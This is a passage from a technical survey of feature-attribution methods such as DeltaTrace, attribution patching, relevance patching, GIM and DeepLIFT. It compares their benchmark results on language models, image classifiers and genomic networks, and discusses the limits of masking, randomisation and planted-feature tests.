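DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence than any other method on the multi-query tasks, but masking its highest-scoring tokens lowered the response's probability more slowly. The two tests measure different things, since a model may rely on words that annotators didn't mark. On HotpotQA, where an example counts only if the method finds all the supporting facts, AttnLRP had the best recall, ahead of DeltaTrace by one example out of 48.

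A stricter version of the masking test, called MAS, also checks whether the sizes of the positive scores match the fall in log-probability. DeltaTrace did best on 11 of the 13 tasks, all except those with four and eight queries.

On Qwen3.5-9B, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the better RISE score on 9 tasks and the better MAS score on 12. FlashTrace had the better RISE score on all three multi-query tasks and on the longest chain of variable assignments, and the better MAS score on the eight-query task. DeltaTrace had higher recall on every task where they measured it, and the gap was largest on HotpotQA, where DeltaTrace scored 95.8 per cent and FlashTrace 58.3.

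The masking tests somewhat favour DeltaTrace because they replace tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that its reference uses. Once a test has masked every eligible token, the prompt is identical to DeltaTrace's reference. The recall results are better evidence in this respect, since the annotations don't depend on masking.

The main comparison also leaves out integrated gradients, the established method most similar to DeltaTrace. Integrated gradients could have used the same reference and explained the same change in log-probability. Without it, the results don't show how much of DeltaTrace's advantage comes from its new rules and how much from comparing two prompts. DeltaTrace certainly needs less computation than a many-step version of integrated gradients, since it uses only two forward runs and one backward pass. In a test on 16 examples, it took about as long as FlashTrace (11.4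 seconds against 12.2) and used less memory.

### Estimating what happens when an activation is replaced

Activation patching directly measures the effect of a component inside a language model, such as an attention head or a neuron. It runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one activation with its value from a reference prompt, then records how much the output changes.

Each replacement takes another forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, the faster method described earlier, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them:

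estimated effect = (reference activation − actual activation) × gradient on the original prompt

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula as gradient×input "rediscovered and renamed". It has the same weakness, because it assumes the gradient at the actual activation stays constant all the way to the reference activation.

Suppose an internal unit of the OR network holds the sum i₁ + i₂. Replacing its value of 2 with the reference value of 0 lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching estimates no effect because the gradient at 2 is zero. Using the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, gives the correct effect, (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1.

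However, a slope between two runs isn't always the better estimate. Attribution patching correctly estimates that resetting i₁ alone has no effect on the output, while DeepLIFT's multiplier of 0.5 would predict a fall of 0.5. DeepLIFT divides up the effect of changing all the components together, whereas activation patching measures the effect of changing one, so the two agree only when components don't interact.

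Kramár and colleagues keep the aim of changing one thing, since their correction for attention replaces a single query or key at a time.

They also found that the estimate can fail even without flat regions. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and when these effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimate far too small. To reduce this risk, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the results. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer.

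### Relevance patching and its successors

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from LRP. This method, relevance patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does. It treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalization as constants. Where a gate multiplies two factors, it halves the gradient so that they don't both receive full credit. For smooth variants of the ReLU, it uses the ratio of the function's output to its input as the slope.

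Researchers tested relevance patching on eight models with 100 pairs of prompts about people giving things to each other, in which the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt in each pair swaps the giver and the recipient. For the outputs of the MLP blocks (the layers between attention layers) in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects from activation patching, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

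In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, relevance patching found sets of components that preserved the model's behaviour about as well as the sets found by integrated gradients with ten steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that their tasks involve predicting single tokens with known reference prompts, and that users must choose suitable rules for each model.

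Relevance patching reduces noise in the gradient, but it doesn't remove the zero-gradient problem, because its coefficients come only from the original prompt. The SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. If a SiLU unit has a pre-activation of −6 on the original prompt and 2 on the reference prompt, replacing the first with the second raises its output by about 1.78. Relevance patching uses a slope of 0.0025 and estimates a rise of 0.02. The Rescale slope is 0.222, which gives the correct rise.

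Freezing the attention weights also has a drawback. If a change in the prompt matters because it redirects attention, the queries and keys responsible receive no credit through those weights. Edin and colleagues warn that this can discard crucial information. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), keeps the path through the softmax but computes its derivative at a higher temperature, where the weights are more equal. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the ordinary derivative is about 0.001, and a temperature of 2 raises it to about 0.015. The slope measured from a reference of equal weights would be 0.072, so here the adjustment recovers only part of the difference, but it doesn't need a reference. Edin and colleagues chose the adjustment by experiment, to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together.

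GIM also treats the divisor in normalization as a constant and halves the gradients of products. To justify the halving, Edin and colleagues multiply a query of 4X by a key of 5X. At X = 3, the product is 12 × 15 = 180, but the gradient times X is 360, so halving the gradient gives the correct value.

Halving is exact here only because the reference is X = 0. If the reference is X = 2, the product at the reference is 80 and the true change is 100. The gradient gives 120 and half the gradient gives 60, so halving makes the estimate worse. The midpoint rule gives the correct value, 4 × 12.5 + 5 × 10 = 100. This matters for patching because the reference is usually another prompt on which neither factor is zero.

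Arora and colleagues' comparison of these methods is the broadest recent one. It uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 task-model pairs, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring components, replaces the others with their activations from the reference prompt, and measures the fraction of the model's preference for the correct answer that remains. The main score, CPR, averages this fraction over different numbers of kept components. CPR can exceed 1 because removing components that reduce the preference for the correct answer strengthens it.

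Arora and colleagues added a second score, compactness, because CPR mostly reflects large sets of components. Compactness rewards small sets that still produce the correct answer. These are the average scores for attention heads and MLP blocks on the validation examples:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation difference | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Relevance patching | 0.72 | 0.26 |
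| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

GIM and AttnLRP match integrated gradients on CPR with a single backward pass per example. They use similar rules, but AttnLRP keeps the ordinary softmax derivative, so GIM's higher temperature seems to add little on this benchmark.

Relevance patching does much worse here than its original tests suggest. On the task of naming the recipient, its CPR for GPT-2 was 0.25, no better than a random order. A variant that restored the gradient through queries and keys scored 1.41, which suggests that freezing the attention weights caused the failure. But the same change left a Qwen model's score at 0.25 and lowered Llama's from 1.11 to 0.41. The benchmark also measures something different from the original tests, since a method can estimate individual effects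 well and still choose a poor set of components to keep together.

Activation patching measures each component's individual effect exactly, but it did not produce the best sets of components. On the benchmark's test examples, Matryoshka attribution scored 0.92 higher in CPR than activation patching and 0.74 higher than AttnLRP. This fits Edin and colleagues' argument that components interact too much for one-at-a-time tests to rank them well.

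Matryoshka attribution avoids the problem by learning the ranking. It repeatedly picks a number of components to keep, partly replaces the others, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. Its lead is large on CPR but only 0.01 over integrated gradients on compactness. The scores can show which components to keep, but they aren't shares of an output, because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. They therefore can't replace contributions that add up to a measured difference. The comparison doesn't include DeepLIFT or DeltaTrace, so it doesn't show how well slopes between two runs would rank the same components.

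## What experiments show about DeepLIFT's scores

DeepLIFT's scores should add up to the difference between the network's output and its output on the reference, which is easy to check. No similar check exists for whether each feature received the right share of that difference. Researchers test this indirectly, for example by erasing the highest-scoring features and measuring how the output changes, or by training on data with planted features that should matter and checking whether those features score highly.

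### Turning one digit into another

For their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2 per cent of the test images correctly. They then erased pixels to try to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

To choose which pixels to erase in each of 1,000 images, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. A large positive difference means that the pixel supports the original digit more than the target. They erased the pixels with positive differences, largest first, up to a limit of 157 (20 per cent of the image). Then they measured how far the log-odds had moved from the original digit towards the target.

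DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the log-odds the most. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that discarding these values also removed the evidence against each digit.

Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, and using 10 points on the path instead of 5 made no difference. The test shows only that saturation and threshold failures rarely changed which pixels to erase, though Shrikumar and colleagues infer more broadly that such failures are uncommon on this data. The Rescale rule also handles saturation but did worse than RevealCancel, so RevealCancel's advantage probably came from treating positive and negative changes separately.

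In this experiment, erasing a pixel meant setting it to its reference value, black. This suits handwritten digits because a digit with part of a stroke missing still looks like handwriting.

### Two motifs in simulated DNA

In the same paper, Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods on artificial DNA, where the right answer was known in advance. They generated sequences of 200 random letters and inserted up to three copies each of two motifs, the short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 recognise. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had only GATA1's, a quarter had only TAL1's and the rest had neither. They trained one network on three tasks: detecting GATA1's motif, TAL1's motif and the two together.

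A motif allows some variation in its letters, so a stretch of DNA can match it strongly or weakly. The strength of a match is the log-odds that the stretch came from the motif rather than the random background. For each sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores each method gave to the letters in each match. They wanted TAL1 matches to score highly on the TAL1 task and low on the GATA1 task, with higher scores for stronger matches. On the joint task, matches to both motifs should score highly, especially in sequences that contain both.

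| Method | Problems on the simulated DNA |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | Credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task; gave no extra credit when both motifs were present; scores jumped with match strength |
| Gradient×input | Scores jumped with match strength; sometimes missed TAL1 on the joint task |
| Integrated gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1 on the joint task |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Sometimes missed TAL1 on the joint task |
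| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Noisier than the mixed version |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer | None of the above |

Gradient×input's scores jumped at a match strength of about 7 and hardly distinguished between stronger matches. This is the threshold problem in a trained network, and it led the method to give too much credit to weak matches, such as a chance occurrence of CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from the real CAGATG.

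The missed motifs were strong TAL1 matches whose total score was zero or less, even though the sequence contained both motifs and the task was to detect both. The Rescale rule had the same fault in the min network. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected the fault.

RevealCancel's scores also fell into tiers, because the method divided the credit for a motif among its copies. A low score could therefore mean that a motif was present more than once.

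This result is good evidence that the difference between the two rules matters in trained networks. But the test and the properties it treats as desirable come from the same paper that introduced the method, and the test used only two relevant patterns, while real genomes contain far more.

### Removing features at random

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on how convincing a heatmap looks. They compared two heatmaps for a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty centre, but occlusion, which resets one pixel at a time, did not. Many people would prefer the first map because the hole is part of what makes the digit a zero. They also removed pixels in the order of each method's scores. The output changed faster with occlusion's order for about the first 20 pixels, and changed more with integrated gradients' order after that. Occlusion was better at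 measuring the effect of single pixels, and integrated gradients at measuring their joint effect.

Their test, Sensitivity-n, covers the whole range between these two cases. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the scores in S = output on the input − output after resetting S to the reference

If n is the total number of features, this is summation-to-delta. If n is 1, occlusion satisfies it by definition.

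Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n features to add up to the drop in output when those features are reset to their reference values. No set of scores can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly. In the OR network at (1, 1), for example, resetting either feature alone changes nothing, but resetting both lowers the output by 1. DeepLIFT's scores of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore satisfy the requirement for n = 2 but not for n = 1, and scores of 0 and 0 would do the reverse.

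Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how close each method came to satisfying the equation. For values of n from 1 to about 80 per cent of the features, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and calculated the correlation between the equation's two sides. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. They tested the Rescale version of DeepLIFT, on networks that classified digits, photographs and film reviews.

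DeepLIFT closely tracked integrated gradients on every task except the LSTM film-review classifier, where DeepLIFT had no rule for products. Occlusion was best for very small sets of features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. A shallow film-review network was nearly linear, and all the methods had correlations close to 1 there. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

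Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every DeepLIFT score would not change the result. Agreement with integrated gradients shows that DeepLIFT is a good fast substitute for that method, but it can't show that DeepLIFT's scores are correct. The networks tested date from 2017 or earlier, so the close match may not carry over to current ones.

### Whether the scores depend on the whole network

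Replacing the weights in a network's last layers with random numbers changes its outputs, so an explanation of those outputs should change too. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf ran this check on methods that modify backpropagation in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). They randomised the weights of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, starting from the last layer, and compared the heatmaps for 200 images before and after.

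Most of the methods produced nearly the same heatmap even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. The heatmaps from DeepLIFT and the basic form of LRP changed, as they should. Sixt and colleagues count basic LRP as a gradient method because it equals gradient×input in ReLU networks. The methods whose heatmaps had barely changed also failed a second check, giving almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one.

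Several of the failing methods pass only positive quantities backwards. At each layer, they multiply a list of scores by a table of non-negative numbers. Take a layer that turns the scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), and apply it three times to two opposite starting points:

(1, 0) → (2, 1) → (5, 4) → (14, 13)

(0, 1) → (1, 2) → (4, 5) → (13, 14)

The results are almost proportional, even though the starting points had nothing in common. A heatmap shows only relative sizes, so after enough layers it looks the same regardless of the values passed back from the last layers. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally behave this way.

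DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it keeps the negative weights, which let positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction from DeepLIFT, its scores converged like those of the other methods, which strongly supports their explanation.

Passing this check is a minimum requirement. The plain gradient also passes it, and a method whose scores depend on every weight in a network can still divide credit badly among the inputs.

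### Changes designed to move the explanation

Ghorbani and colleagues used the random noise in the earlier experiment as a baseline. They also searched for changes that would alter an explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class or changing any pixel value by more than a small limit. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the highest-scoring pixels, another moved the centre of the heatmap, and a third pushed the scores into a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highest scores to a cloud above the truck for DeepLIFT, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

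Such attacks work partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the pre-activation by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε. Changes too small to see can therefore push units across their thresholds. In a network with many units, some respond more than others, so the ranking of the gradients changes, whereas with a single unit all the gradients would be rescaled equally and keep their ranking.

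Ghorbani and colleagues tested SqueezeNet and a small network for CIFAR-10, both now old, so we can learn little about current models from their figures. Regardless of the figures, there is a security concern that someone who controls an image may be able to control what DeepLIFT highlights in it without changing the prediction, so users could not detect the manipulation from the prediction.

### Planted variants in a study of height

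In a much larger test in genetics, *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. They added 400 artificial variants generated to be associated with height, 100 of each of four types. Additive variants have an effect for each copy a person carries, dominant variants need one copy to have an effect, recessive variants need two, and variants of the fourth type come in pairs that have an effect only in combination.

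All the methods ranked every additive variant in the top 1 per cent. For the other types, the shares in the top 1 per cent were:

| Method | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 99% | 15% | 20% |
| DeepLIFT | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 99% | 24% | 21% |
| Standard linear association test | 83% | 0% | 0% |

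SmoothGrad averages a method's scores over copies of the input with random noise added. The close match between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients supports what Ancona and colleagues found. It is more surprising that the plain gradient did better than both, since DeepLIFT was meant to improve on it.

The reference probably explains much of this lead. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype at each position as the reference, then averaged the absolute scores over about 33,000 people. DeepLIFT gives a position a score of zero in everyone who has the common genotype there. Only 10 to 14 per cent of people carried each dominant variant, so most of the scores in its average were zeros. The gradient doesn't use a reference, so it doesn't have these zeros. SmoothGrad adds noise that moves the common genotypes away from the reference, which may partly explain why it helped DeepLIFT so much.

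A variant that few people carry contributes little to differences in height across a population, so DeepLIFT's low average scores for such variants are not errors. But someone searching for variants that affect height cares about the effect per copy, and the gradient is better suited to finding them.

Reynolds and Pan also gave a network a decoy for every real variant, with the decoy's genotypes shuffled among the participants so that they carried no information about height. They used the number of decoys in the top-scoring 1 per cent to estimate what share of the real variants in that group were truly associated with height. The estimate was 77 per cent for DeepLIFT, 85 per cent for DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad and 92 per cent for the plain gradient. Across ten networks trained from different starting points, a typical variant's DeepLIFT score had a standard deviation of 46 per cent of its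 mean, compared with 38 per cent for the gradient.

The decoys don't fully reproduce the correlations between real variants, which people often inherit together. Sengupta and colleagues prove that when two features always have the same value, DeepLIFT divides the credit between them in proportion to their weights. If one feature's weight is three times the other's, its score is too, even though both features carry the same information.

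*Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* used DeepLIFT to rank genes and warns that the method has no calibrated false-positive rate. The paper treats genes that only DeepLIFT highlights as hypotheses that need independent confirmation. The results on height support that caution.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five explanation methods on three large networks pretrained on DNA. They adapted each network to predict where five proteins bind, and compared the explanations with binding sites known from experiments.

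The methods often disagreed. The average rank correlation between any two of them was below 0.4. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the most similar lists of the 20 most important positions, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 (the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either). Two lists of 20 with this similarity share about 13 positions, or roughly two thirds, although Zhou and colleagues read the figure as agreement on fewer than half. This is less agreement than in the older tests but still substantial.

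Zhou and colleagues then masked positions in order of importance. For the protein CTCF on one of the networks, Nucleotide Transformer v3, the prediction fell more slowly when they masked DeepLIFT's top positions than when they masked the top positions from integrated gradients, single-letter mutation or LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. One possible reason is that large DNA networks often contain attention layers, which standard DeepLIFT software doesn't handle correctly.

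On the same network, all five methods found CTCF's long, distinctive motif reasonably well but almost completely failed to find the binding sites of SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions rich in G and C or in A and T. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the overall mix of letters confounded the explanations. If the network itself predicted binding from that mix, an accurate explanation would not point to the binding site.

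Results for images were more favourable to DeepLIFT. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), its Rescale rule did better than the plain gradient on all eight measures and better than integrated gradients with a black reference on six. But SmoothGrad, which here averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image, did better than DeepLIFT on seven. Averaging over noise was also a strong competitor in the study of height.

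### What erasing features can establish

Many of these tests, like DeltaTrace's masking tests, erase features and check how the output changes. Erasing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so if the output falls, the network may have lost evidence or may be responding unpredictably to a strange input. Sarpong and Commey list such implausible inputs as a common source of misleading explanations.

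For SP1 and TBP, by contrast, the predicted probability stayed close to 1 as Zhou and colleagues masked more and more of the sequence. If a network still predicts binding when most of the letters are masked, no ranking of the letters can do well on the test.

A remedy called ROAR erases the features throughout the training data and trains a new network on the result, so the erased inputs are no longer unusual. But the new network may rely on different features from the original. If two features carry the same information and ROAR erases the one the original network used, the new network can use the other and lose no accuracy. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on ROAR, both worse than a random ranking, although only guided backpropagation ignores the later layers. Retraining also takes too much computation for genome-wide data,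 according to Reynolds and Pan.

Deletion tests can also miss real differences between methods. RevealCancel was designed to divide credit differently from Rescale in cases like the min network at (3, 1). But resetting either input to zero lowers that network's output to 0, so the test gives the same result whichever input is reset first.

Tests that plant features with a known effect don't require erasing anything, but the network may not have learned the effect. If a recessive variant in the study of height gets a low score, DeepLIFT may have failed, or the score may be accurate because the network doesn't use that variant. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) similarly notes that the reliability of attribution methods depends strongly on the function the network has learned.

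Comparing several methods on the same network helps to show whether a failure comes from the method or the network. The plain gradient found 99 per cent of the dominant variants in the network where DeepLIFT found 39 per cent, so the network had learned most of them, and the gap came from DeepLIFT and its reference. When every method fails, as with SP1 and TBP, the network is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues also recommend comparing each method with a random ranking, which shows how much the output falls from masking alone. In their survey of 3,575 genomics papers, 86 per cent used only one explanation method.
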